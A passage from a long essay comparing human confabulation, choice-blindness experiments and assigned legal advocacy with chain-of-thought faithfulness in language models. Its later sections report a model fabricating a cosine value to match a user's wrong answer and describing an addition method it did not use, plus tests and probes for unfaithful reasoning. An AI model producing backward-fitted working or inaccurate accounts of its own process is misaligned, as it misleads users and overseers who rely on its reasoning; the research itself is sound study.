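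In the best-known case, which Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described in 1978, a patient called P.S. saw a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. He then picked related pictures from a set in full view, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When the researchers asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled speech had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga later argued that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of actions in this way after they happen.

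The speaking half of P.S.'s brain was handed the shovel as an answer, and he immediately explained it as his own choice. The case shows that a person can give a fluent and apparently sincere reason for a choice without access to what caused it. But it cannot show how often healthy people do this, because surgeons had cut the connection that might have carried that information to the speaking half.

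### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to create a similar situation in healthy people. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and, while looking at it, explained the choice. On some trials, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind each photograph to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

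Each of 120 people judged 15 pairs, three of which ended in a swap. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some five, and some as long as they liked. The researchers dropped two people who had seen how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them, or 13%, as they happened. The researchers then interviewed everyone with increasingly pointed questions, and finally let those who suspected a trick pick out the photographs they thought had changed. Even when the researchers counted people who also picked out unswapped photographs, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They were no better at detecting swaps between quite dissimilar faces. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

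Each participant also explained three choices that had not been swapped, so the researchers could compare reasons for a choice a person had made with reasons for one they had not. Raters who did not know which was which scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference. The two sets were also alike in length, laughter and how often people could give no reason. The only difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, though in only 5% of those explanations.

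Some of the explanations must have been invented. One participant had chosen a blonde woman but, when holding the other photograph, said they chose her for her dark hair. Others must have come from the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn-looking woman praised her smile. Many were too general to classify, because they would fit almost any face.

The raters might have missed something subtle, so *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) analysed the wording of a new set of explanations, 228 for real choices and 163 for undetected swaps. It measured more than 30 features, including hedges, pauses, pronouns and the variety of words. In the longer explanations, which averaged 97 words, people used slightly more nouns for real choices (8.9% of words against 7.8%) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7%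 against 3.7%). Neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations, and neither would remain significant after the standard correction for testing so many features. The same methods found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they could detect differences in wording.

This is the closest human test of whether explaining a reached answer differs from explaining an assigned one, and the two kinds of explanation look much the same. The neuroscientists James Moore and Patrick Haggard, commenting on Johansson and colleagues, suggested that people may justify their real choices by the same process that produces the false justifications. That is a reasonable guess, but similar wording does not establish it, because one person who says "She has nice eyes" may be remembering a reason while another is inventing one. The participants had also looked at both faces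 before choosing, so they may already have noticed something they liked about the one they rejected.

A person holding a swapped photograph believes the choice was their own, whereas when a user openly tells a model to argue for B, the instruction shows where B came from. Lawyers and others who argue an assigned side likewise know that someone assigned it to them. A closer match to the swapped photograph is the prefill, where a researcher inserts an answer into the model's own turn. Researchers have since run choice-blindness tests on models in much this way.

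### Defending the opposite opinion

A snap judgment about a stranger's face may be easy to forget, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on opinions people might be expected to care about. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated general moral principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a lightly glued slip had come away and exposed new wording next to the same rating, with "permitted" in place of "forbidden".

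Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, usually thinking they had misread the statement. But 69% accepted at least one of their two reversals. Three raters who did not know the participants' original answers then judged which side each explanation supported. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The stronger the reversed rating, the more strongly participants tended to argue for it.

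People were more likely to correct a reversal the further their rating was from the middle of the scale, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of their most extreme ratings. Their likelihood of correcting a reversal did not depend on how strong they said their moral opinions were in general.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested whether people come to hold the view they defend. In the first of two experiments, 140 people marked their agreement with 12 political proposals on a tablet. The software then moved two of their marks to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out each proposal and said where their mark was, while the other half also explained why they held that view. Participants corrected about half of the altered marks. They all rated the same proposals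 again a few minutes later and about a week later, before the researchers revealed the trick.

Attitudes shifted towards the false answers in both groups, and the shift lasted at least a week. It was much larger among those who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, having to explain the answer must have increased the shift, though the extra time spent thinking about the proposal may account for some of it. The effect may depend on the topic. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) studied faces instead of politics in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. According to Strandberg and colleagues, they found that preferences changed in the short term but not a week later.

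These results complicate the idea of a rationalization. The software produced the altered mark, so the arguments a person gave for it could not have. But those arguments apparently helped to produce the person's answer a week later. Someone who repeated them then would be at least partly right about why they held the view, but would still not know how they had come to it.

How often people accept a false answer varies widely with the set-up. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports that participants corrected 12% of altered answers in one experiment and 41% in another. The first used a magic trick with a paper survey and the second did not, though the experiments also differed in other ways. This may be because people reason from the evidence in front of them. A paper form does not normally change by itself, so if the marks are in your handwriting, they are probably your opinions. In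 Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of chatbot responses online. A later page showed them the response they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it, and they objected to only 9% of 200 swaps.

### What the experiments may have missed

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon responded to this kind of scepticism in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can accurately report what they are currently attending to, and that the accuracy of a report depends on when and how a researcher asks for it. Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 while thinking aloud might say "144", then "720", then "864". These are steps in the calculation, and the person can say them without any theory of how people multiply. If the researcher waits until afterwards, the person may have forgotten some of the steps. If the researcher then asks why the person did something,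 the person may answer by inferring a reason.

On this account, the researchers in the stockings experiment asked shoppers for something they had never had in mind. A shopper may think "this one feels finer", but is unlikely to think "I prefer this one because it is on the right". The researchers could identify position as a cause only by comparing the choices of many people, which no single shopper could do.

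The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what intermediate results they reach, but deny that people can observe the process that leads from one result to the next. For example, someone who recalls their mother's maiden name by first thinking of an uncle's surname can truthfully report that step, but cannot say how the uncle's surname came to mind.

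Ben Newell and David Shanks go further in their 2014 review *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, arguing that many experiments underestimate awareness because researchers ask about the wrong thing, ask too late or use an insensitive measure. Shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far, and tended to prefer the latest one. Position would then have affected the choice only through the order of comparison. A shopper who said the last pair seemed better could have been right about the immediate reason, even though the difference in quality was imaginary. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptical readings of the experiment rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

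A similar objection applies to choice blindness, since a person may notice a swap and say nothing. Johansson and colleagues concede that they would probably have caught more detections by asking people on every trial whether the face had changed. They did not ask because they wanted to study ordinary, unsuspicious choices, and ordinary conversation does not include such checks. In Wu's experiment, nine people never objected to a swap but could describe the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Somebody who notices the wrong photograph and politely praises it anyway is playing along rather than confabulating. Playing along probably explains some of the cases, but it does not easily explain why many participants were surprised when Johansson and colleagues told them about the trick, or why a change of political attitude would last a week.

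In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the participant recall in detail how they had chosen. The interviewer avoided asking why, and kept returning the participant to what they had looked at and felt. Participants detected the swap in 80% of cases when they had this help, but without it they missed most swaps, as in the original experiment.

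The result shows that people can often still remember a choice a few moments later, even though they rarely consult that memory on their own. It is weaker evidence that people can recall their reasons for the choice. Talking about a face for several minutes will make it easier to recognize, and a person can know which face they picked without knowing what made them pick it. To test whether people can recall their reasons, an experimenter would have to control a cause of the choice, as Maier did with the swinging cord, and see whether the interview helped people name that cause.

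### Can a made-up reason be useful?

Fiery Cushman accepts in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that people often make up their reasons afterwards, but argues that doing so is useful. Habits, instincts and social norms guide much of what people do, and each may contain information that the person has never put into words. A person can extract some of that information by asking what beliefs and desires would make an action sensible, and then use it in later reasoning. Suppose a cook salts pasta water out of a habit learned from their parents but, when asked why, says that it makes the pasta taste better. That isn't why the cook does it, but it is true, and the cook can apply it to potatoes.

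Cushman's argument depends on where the action came from. The cook's habit is informative because earlier cooks kept what worked. The swapped photograph is not evidence of the participant's taste, because the experimenter chose it. An answer that a researcher assigns to a consultant at random is similarly uninformative. Arguing for it may turn up good evidence, but the assignment itself is no reason to think the answer correct. Cushman's defence therefore applies to many rationalizations of answers people reached themselves, but to an assigned answer only if whoever assigned it knew something about the question.

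### Which reasons people report well

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report their reasons accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and few other plausible causes are present. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting them will give the right reason. People who follow rules they have learned also do fairly well. Clinical psychologists who interpret test scores and stockbrokers who assess shares can describe at least roughly how much weight they give each factor, perhaps because they learned those weights in training. People can also report the steps of a calculation or a plan if they do so while working on it.

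People are bad at identifying causes that seem irrelevant to the question, such as the order in which they saw the options, an earlier item that made the next one look better by comparison, or the presence of other people. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when there were more bystanders, but they persistently denied that the bystanders had influenced them. A long delay makes people's explanations less accurate, because they may forget the real cause and substitute a conventional one.

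The psychological evidence narrows the contrast between a reached answer and an assigned one but does not remove it. Both speakers may construct their reasons in the same way. The speaker who reached the answer may have no special knowledge of what caused it, but can still be right. The readers of the job file correctly identified what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, even if they were only applying common sense. A participant who explains why they chose a face they had rejected cannot be right, however sensible the reason sounds.

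## The view that an argument can be judged without knowing its origin

Suppose someone picks a photograph of one woman, is handed a photograph of another, and explains the choice by praising the second woman's smile. They are wrong about why they chose, but they may be right about the smile. Reasons can support a conclusion even if they had nothing to do with how the speaker came to hold it. On this view, someone judging the argument should ask whether the premises are true and support the conclusion, and leave the question of how the speaker reached it to psychologists.

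The view is easiest to defend when the reader can check everything. Suppose a model lists the rotation periods of the four planets and says that Jupiter's is the shortest. The reader can look up the periods and compare them, which would also show that the argument for Saturn is wrong. It makes no difference whether the model worked out the answer, took a professor's word for it or was told to argue for Jupiter.

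The view is also practical, since a reader who insisted on knowing the origin of every argument could accept very few of them.

Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, called finding a conclusion the context of discovery and defending it publicly the context of justification, which became philosophers' standard terms. Real thinking is vague and skips steps that a complete argument would need, so Reichenbach left it to psychology. The theory of knowledge deals instead with a "rational reconstruction", a series of steps that would justify the conclusion, whether or not anybody took them in that order. A published mathematical proof comes close to such a reconstruction, since it may look nothing like the way the mathematician found the theorem. He thought a mismatch with actual thinking was never a fair objection to a reconstruction.

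Reichenbach held that a reconstruction has to correspond to the thinking it replaces, and he remarked that people who see a good one feel that they only now understand what they thought. An argument for an assigned answer may have no earlier thinking to correspond to. The claim that origin never matters therefore goes further than Reichenbach did.

### Judges who decide first and explain afterwards

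Judges publish reasons for their decisions, and lawyers have long argued about whether those reasons produce the decisions. Hutcheson (1929), a federal judge in Texas, wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* that in difficult cases he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. In one patent case, he waited to see whether the device would strike him as a real invention. It did, and he wrote an opinion so full of legal language that both sides accepted the result.

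Hutcheson thought lawyers worked in the same way, except that a lawyer has "a predetermined destination" and keeps only the hunches that lead there, while a judge follows a hunch wherever it goes. The judge reaches an answer before writing the reasons for it, whereas the lawyer is assigned one.

Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal judge, argued that judges usually work backwards from a tentative conclusion because everyone does. One of his examples came from the law professor Leon Tulin, who had compared how different states treated drunk drivers who injured people. Courts in Georgia held that recklessness could amount to "intent to kill", and courts in Iowa held that it could not. Georgia's penalty for reckless driving was light and Iowa's was heavy, so these seemingly conflicting readings of intent let the courts impose roughly the same punishment. If Frank was right about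 the motive, someone using the opinions to predict how Georgia's courts would rule after the state raised its penalty might well be wrong.

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom replied in 1961 that Frank and his opponents were describing different things. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, credits this reply with giving Reichenbach's distinction its force in legal theory. Wasserstrom imagined a scientist who writes a thousand chemical formulas on slips of paper, draws one from a hat and announces a vaccine against cancer. The method is absurd, but a trial can separately test whether the vaccine works. Likewise, a judge's hunch may come from anywhere, provided the judge can justify the decision before issuing it.

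Frank would have accepted much of this. He said that a judge who cannot find acceptable premises for a conclusion will drop it and look for another, unless the judge is "arbitrary or mad". So the search for reasons has some influence on the answer, even though the answer came first. By contrast, a lawyer who finds no good argument may advise the client to settle, but cannot switch sides and argue for the opponent.

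How much the need to find a supporting legal principle influences a judge depends on how often the search fails. James Kent, a New York judge of the early nineteenth century, wrote that he first saw where justice lay, then looked for authorities and "almost always found principles suited to my view of the case". If the law nearly always supplies a suitable principle, having to find one will rarely change a judge's mind.

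Published reasons still matter, because other people can test them and later courts will apply them. Hutcheson had known judges with excellent judgment whose decisions higher courts upheld, but hardly ever for the reasons the judges gave. The higher courts could find better reasons for the same result without knowing how the judge had reached it.

The law does examine a judge's motives when there is a specific reason for suspicion. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction by a village mayor who acted as judge and received a fee only when he convicted. The Court held that the defendant had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him. A lawyer's pay may depend on winning, because the lawyer does not decide the case.

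### When the advocate chooses the evidence

Wasserstrom's example works because the vaccine can be tested independently of how the scientist chose the formula. Doctors can give it to some people and not to others, and drawing the formula from a hat has no effect on who falls ill. An argument is different if the person who makes it also chose which evidence to include.

Suppose ten facts of equal weight bear on a question. Seven of them favour answer B if B is right, but only three do if B is wrong, and the rest count against it. A neutral researcher picks three facts at random, and all three favour B. The chance of this is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8, or about 29%, if B is right, and 3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8, or less than 1%, if B is wrong. The three facts therefore favour B by 35 to 1. An advocate who knows all ten facts can find three that favour B in either case, so the advocate's argument gives no reason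 to prefer B, even if it matches the researcher's word for word.

The view can be written as an equation. If *H* is the conclusion, *E* the evidence presented and *O* the origin of the argument, it holds that

p(*H* | *E*, *O*) = p(*H* | *E*).

Once the judge has the evidence, the argument's origin adds nothing if the evidence proves the conclusion, as the rotation periods do, or includes everything relevant. The origin can matter if the evidence is a selection, because it then shows how somebody made that selection.

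A defender of the view can answer that the remedy is to show the judge the missing facts. If another advocate presents every fact against B, the judge sees seven facts on one side and three on the other, and no longer needs to know why either advocate took their side.

### How courts make assigned advocacy safe

Courts in the English and American tradition depend on having an advocate for each side. Lawyers argue for the client who hires them or whom the court assigns to them, and everyone in the courtroom knows which side each lawyer is on. Hutcheson believed that only this made it safe for judges to decide as he did. A lawyer who wants to win will find precedents that a judge thinking alone would miss, and will press the judge to take them seriously.

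Rules also limit what the lawyers can do. Witnesses testify under oath and answer questions from the other side's lawyer, and what the lawyers say does not count as evidence. Rule 3.4 of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which US states have adapted, bars lawyers from falsifying evidence or helping a witness testify falsely (*Fairness to Opposing Party & Counsel*, 2022). Before trial, they must make a reasonable effort to hand over what the other side properly requests. At trial, they may not bring up matters that they do not reasonably believe are relevant or that no admissible evidence will support.

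Under the duty of candour in Rule 3.3, lawyers may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to the court. They must also point out binding legal authority that goes directly against their client if the other side has missed it, but they need not give "a disinterested exposition of the law", according to the commentary published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch. In an ordinary civil case, lawyers have no similar general duty to volunteer damaging facts, because under the rules the opponent is responsible for finding them.

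American lawyers also may not tell the court their personal opinion of the case. Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.4*, which uses the same wording as the ABA's, forbids a lawyer at trial to say whether they personally think a cause is just, a witness is believable or a defendant is guilty. A lawyer may not say "I know this man, and I believe him," but may say that the evidence shows the defendant was elsewhere.

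The rule against lawyers vouching for their clients applies this view by keeping the lawyer's own belief out of the argument. It also protects clients whose lawyers doubt them. If vouching were allowed, jurors might reasonably take a lawyer's silence as a sign of disbelief. Lawyers would then feel pressure to vouch for every client, and the jury would learn little from it.

### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

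A court could avoid one-sided selection by appointing a neutral investigator to look for evidence on both sides. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) gave an economic argument for hiring two opposed advocates instead. Their argument is about the incentive to look for evidence and does not assume that the neutral investigator is dishonest.

In a simple version of their model, a ministry can raise a tax, lower it or leave it alone. Somebody can search for evidence in favour of raising it at a cost *K*, and the search succeeds with probability *x*. A separate search for evidence in favour of lowering it has the same cost and chance of success. If both searches succeed, the evidence cancels out and the ministry leaves the tax alone. The ministry cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can base their pay only on its final decision.

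The ministry cannot pay a neutral investigator for leaving the tax alone, because the investigator could earn that by doing nothing. It therefore has to pay an amount *w* for a change in either direction. After searching on one side, the investigator has to consider whether to search on the other. The second search produces a change if the first found nothing, which adds *x*(1 − *x*) to the chance of being paid. But if both searches succeed, the evidence cancels out and the investigator loses the payment, which takes away *x*². The second search is worth the cost only if

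*x*(1 − 2*x*)*w* ≥ *K*.

If *x* is one half or more, no payment is large enough to make an investigator look further, because the investigator has probably already found something and has too much to lose by continuing.

Now suppose the ministry hires one advocate for raising the tax and another for lowering it, and pays each only if it makes the change they argued for. Each advocate wins if their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, so it is enough that

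*x*(1 − *x*)*w* ≥ *K*.

An advocate never loses money by finding more evidence, because it is the opponent who looks for evidence that could cancel it out. If a search costs $1,000 and succeeds 30% of the time, the ministry must pay a neutral investigator $3,500 on average to search both sides. It pays the two advocates $2,000 in total, which just covers their searches.

The advantage in this example comes from tying pay to the decision. If the ministry could pay for each piece of evidence, a neutral investigator would investigate both sides for the same $2,000. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts in which pay also depends on the information provided, and still finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones, especially when they argue against each other.

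The argument also assumes that nobody can fake evidence and that the two advocates are equally able to find it. If one side can afford a much better search, the other may be silent only because it ran out of money. Still, the argument gives a reason to assign someone an answer they did not reach themselves, because someone defending one side may look harder for evidence than someone who wants the matter settled.

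### What an assigned side does to the advocate

An advocate who has to argue for a position may start to believe it. The advocate's belief would not affect a jury that heard both sides and weighed only the evidence. But lawyers also use their private judgment to advise clients, predict verdicts and negotiate settlements, and nobody on the other side can correct that judgment.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied the effect on negotiations. They gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had the same information. Before negotiating, they estimated what a fair settlement would be and what the judge had awarded.

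Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the testimony, 28% failed to reach a settlement, compared with 6% of pairs who learned their roles afterwards. The facts, roles and incentives were the same, so the difference must come from reading the case with a side already in mind. Participants who knew their side while reading presumably noticed and remembered more of what helped it, and then expected a fair-minded judge to agree with them.

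Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to represent one side in a classroom exercise. Within 40 minutes, their predictions of the outcome were substantially biased towards their own side. The bias did not shrink when they were reminded that prediction calls for a more neutral outlook than advocacy.

In ten experiments with 3,104 people, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020, *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*) found that an incentive to advocate for someone was enough to change what people believed about character, guilt and punishment. The bias appeared even in professional lawyers, who are trained to keep what they argue separate from what they believe. It also appeared in beliefs that are normally very stable, and when people could earn money by being accurate.

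Competitive debaters also have practice at arguing either side. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international competitions that assign experienced debaters to a side at random. Before the debate began, the debaters' factual beliefs had already moved towards their assigned side, and they had become more confident that it was right. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but neither an hour of hearing both sides nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed them.

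Strandberg and colleagues found that people's political attitudes shifted after they defended altered survey answers that they took for their own. People don't have to make that mistake to start believing an assigned answer, since debaters can come to believe a side they know the organisers assigned them.

These results support the ban on personal opinions. If a lawyer's confidence comes partly from the assignment, it is poor evidence about the case, even if the lawyer is sincere. The results also make it harder to distinguish an assigned answer from a sincere one, because a debater may sincerely believe the motion by the end of the round even though that belief began with a random assignment.

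### When the advocate is an expert

Expert witnesses are a harder case for the view, because courts rely on their judgment as well as their arguments. A lawyer may openly take a side, but an expert who scores a prisoner's risk of reoffending is supposed to give the same score whichever side pays. Studies of real cases have found that opposing experts tended to score the same offenders in their own side's favour, though this might be because lawyers picked experts who already leaned their way.

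To rule this out, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored the offenders on two widely used risk scales. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. Because the researchers assigned the experts to sides, the lawyers' choice of experts cannot explain the difference.

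Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* distinguishes adversarial allegiance, a bias that an expert may not notice, from deliberately slanting testimony, which professional rules forbid. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so they could see how they compared. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that when the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to the bias, the experts typically named people unlike themselves.

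A risk score is hard to judge on its merits because it combines many small decisions about a long file into one number. A court can question the expert about those decisions or hear another expert from the other side. But if the court has only one expert and cannot redo the scoring, it needs to know who hired that expert. The same applies to any argument with a step that the person judging it must take on trust.

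### Sincere and role-played dissent

If only an argument's merits counted, listeners would respond to it the same way whether the speaker believed it or was playing a role. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2001. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others agreed with them that the amount should be low. In some versions, another person argued for a high amount. Participants believed either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written the same arguments in advance for both cases.

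Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held, instead of exploring other possibilities. Another experiment varied what people knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion and measured the number and quality of the solutions they came up with. Sincere dissent worked better than playing devil's advocate, even when listeners knew the devil's advocate really held the position.

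In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that real disagreement stimulates people to think, whereas they cannot properly argue with someone who is only pretending. The listeners were not necessarily being unreasonable, because a sincere dissenter gives them both an argument and the information that someone who considered the case reached a different conclusion, while a devil's advocate gives them only the argument.

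The experiments measured how people thought and what they proposed, not how often a judge picks the right answer. They still suggest that disclosing an assignment has a drawback. Disclosure warns listeners not to treat the speaker's support as a sign that the answer is right, but it may also make them less willing to think through a good argument.

### An advocate without an opponent

Advocacy is less safe when only one side appears, as when someone asks for an emergency restraining order and there is no time to hear the other party. The ABA's Rule 3.3(d) therefore requires the lawyer to tell the judge all the material facts they know that would help the judge decide, including those that hurt their own client, which the opponent would normally raise.

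A consultant in an AI experiment who argues for an assigned answer usually has that lawyer's role without the extra duty, and nobody looks for the evidence it leaves out. In the tax example, a ministry that hired only the advocate for raising the tax would raise it whenever that advocate found evidence. In 30% of those cases, an opposing advocate would have found evidence that cancelled out the first advocate's evidence.

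In principle, it helps that the judge can question a consultant. In the example with ten facts, a consultant arguing for a wrong answer has only three true facts to offer, and a judge who kept asking for more would eventually notice that there were none. But the judge would have to know that a right answer should have more than three facts behind it, and the consultant would have to be unable or unwilling to invent a fourth. In court, another lawyer who knows the case can expose an invented fact, and a lawyer caught inventing one may be punished. A judge who knows less than the consultant has to catch the invention without that help.

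Asking advocates to look for weaknesses in their own case may be more useful than asking them to be neutral. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) had participants in the motorcycle case list the weaknesses in their own side's position before negotiating, and far fewer negotiations failed. The task was specific, unlike the reminder that Spamann's students received. The method still depends on the advocate naming the weaknesses honestly, and those participants had no judge to persuade.

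Readers of the hinted model's argument for Saturn lack an even more basic safeguard. Unless they have seen the professor's remark, they don't know that the argument is one-sided, whereas a judge who hears only one lawyer at least knows that another side exists.

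## Does a model work differently when the answer comes first?

A reader of the hinted model's argument for Saturn sees only the text, but researchers can also examine the computation that produced it. If an explanation must report what produced the answer, it matters whether a model that starts from an answer reasons differently from one that is still looking for it. If explanations are reconstructions in both cases, the two models' computations should be very similar. Someone who judges arguments on their merits can mostly ignore the computation, unless it shows that the model chose its premises to fit the answer.

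### Working backwards from the user's answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, produced individual answers. They described its computation in terms of "features", internal components that each respond to something recognisable, such as a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9. For a given prompt, they mapped which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced the next word. This map, called an attribution graph, is a hypothesis, which they tested by suppressing or swapping features and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

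In one prompt, a user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate that cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and got 4 too. According to the graph, it had found the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, because the next step was to multiply by 5. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.76 and the answer is 3.

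When the question contained √0.64 instead of the cosine, the model also wrote 0.8, but the graph showed it working forward from the square root of 64. The written steps were nearly the same in both cases, even though the model had worked backward from the 4 to get 0.8 in the cosine case. A reader who takes that 0.8 as evidence for the 4 is therefore misled.

Working backwards can be harmless. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about the research, compares the cosine example to writing verse, where Claude chooses a line's last word and then writes the line to lead to it. A poet can work this way without misleading anyone, but a calculation written to reach a chosen number is misleading because it looks like a check on that number.

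The same research includes an answer that the model reached by itself but explained wrongly. Asked for 36 + 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum, and the other determined that it must end in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools.

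The researchers had good evidence that the model uses the last-digit feature to add, because the feature was also active in text that isn't about arithmetic. For example, it was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a prediction that requires adding 36 to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

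The model's account of its addition resembles the explanations Nisbett and Wilson collected, in which people reported what would normally cause a choice. It describes how people usually add, and it would convince most readers. It is also a valid proof that the sum is 95. But a reader who used it to predict the model's mistakes would expect forgotten carries, when the model may be more likely to misjudge the rough size of the sum.

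These are single examples from one small model, and the graphs are incomplete. In other experiments on the same model, the researchers had to push features quite hard to get interesting effects, which they took as a sign they had found only part of the mechanism. Still, in these examples, the model used the user's answer in a way it could not have used an answer it had yet to find, but reaching an answer on its own did not make its explanation faithful.

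### Cutting off or corrupting the reasoning

Before researchers could trace features like this, they tested written reasoning by changing it and checking whether the answer changed. Lanham, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them. If a model gives the same answer after one sentence as after ten, it apparently did not need the other nine, and if a planted mistake leaves the answer unchanged, the model apparently did not rely on the mistaken step.

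The models' answers depended heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Writing the reasoning improved accuracy, and the gain did not seem to come from the extra computing time alone or from the phrasing. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning by these measures. The models are from 2023, but researchers still use versions of the tests.

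One objection is that the tests partly measure accuracy. Suppose a strong model gets 90 of 100 questions right without reasoning and 95 with it, while a weak model gets 30 right without reasoning and 80 with it. The strong model must get at least 85 right both times, so removing the reasoning leaves at least 85 of its answers unchanged. The weak model can get at most 30 right both times and at most 20 wrong both times, so at most 50 of its answers stay the same. The strong model's reasoning will look less faithful simply because of the difference in accuracy. That reasoning may still be honest, just as a person who already knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can write out honest working.

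*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) deals with part of this problem by using only questions that the model answered correctly, which keeps failures at the task from counting as unfaithfulness. It corrupts one reasoning step, deletes the steps after it and looks for the point where the corruption has the greatest effect. However, a model that had the answer before writing the steps can still answer correctly after one is corrupted.

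Another difficulty is that needing the reasoning is different from following it, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out. Cox and colleagues tested both on the five models whose answers they had read before the reasoning began. When they replaced the chain of thought with three dots, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Yet misleading reasoning often changed their answers to the anachronism questions, so the models followed wrong reasoning there even though they didn't need reasoning to answer.

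One objection, nicknamed "Schrödinger's CoT" (chain of thought), is that measuring the effect of the reasoning alters it. Someone whose paper is taken away halfway through a long multiplication may finish it in their head, but that doesn't show they weren't using the paper. Similarly, a model that must answer immediately may do internally what it would otherwise have done in writing. The test is useful for measuring what the model can do without the text, but it doesn't show how the model used the text when it was there.

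*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tries to measure the route that information takes instead. In faithful reasoning, the information relevant to the answer goes from the prompt into the chain of thought and from there into the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, it goes directly from the prompt to the answer. Training designed to close this shortcut made models' use of hints more visible in their reasoning, including on held-out math problems with wrong hints. This is encouraging, but an answer can pass through the written reasoning and still be a rationalization. In the cosine example, the user's 4 entered the chain of thought as 0.8 and came out as 4 again.

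### Reading a hint's influence from the activations

A probe does not change the model's reasoning, so it avoids the objection about measurement. As a model processes each word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. Cox and colleagues recorded these lists at the last point before the reasoning. They averaged them over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

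*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no).

The result, *w*, is a direction, and the probe scores a new question by how closely the model's list of activations points in that direction. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen "yes" question a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question. A high AUC shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model might not use it.

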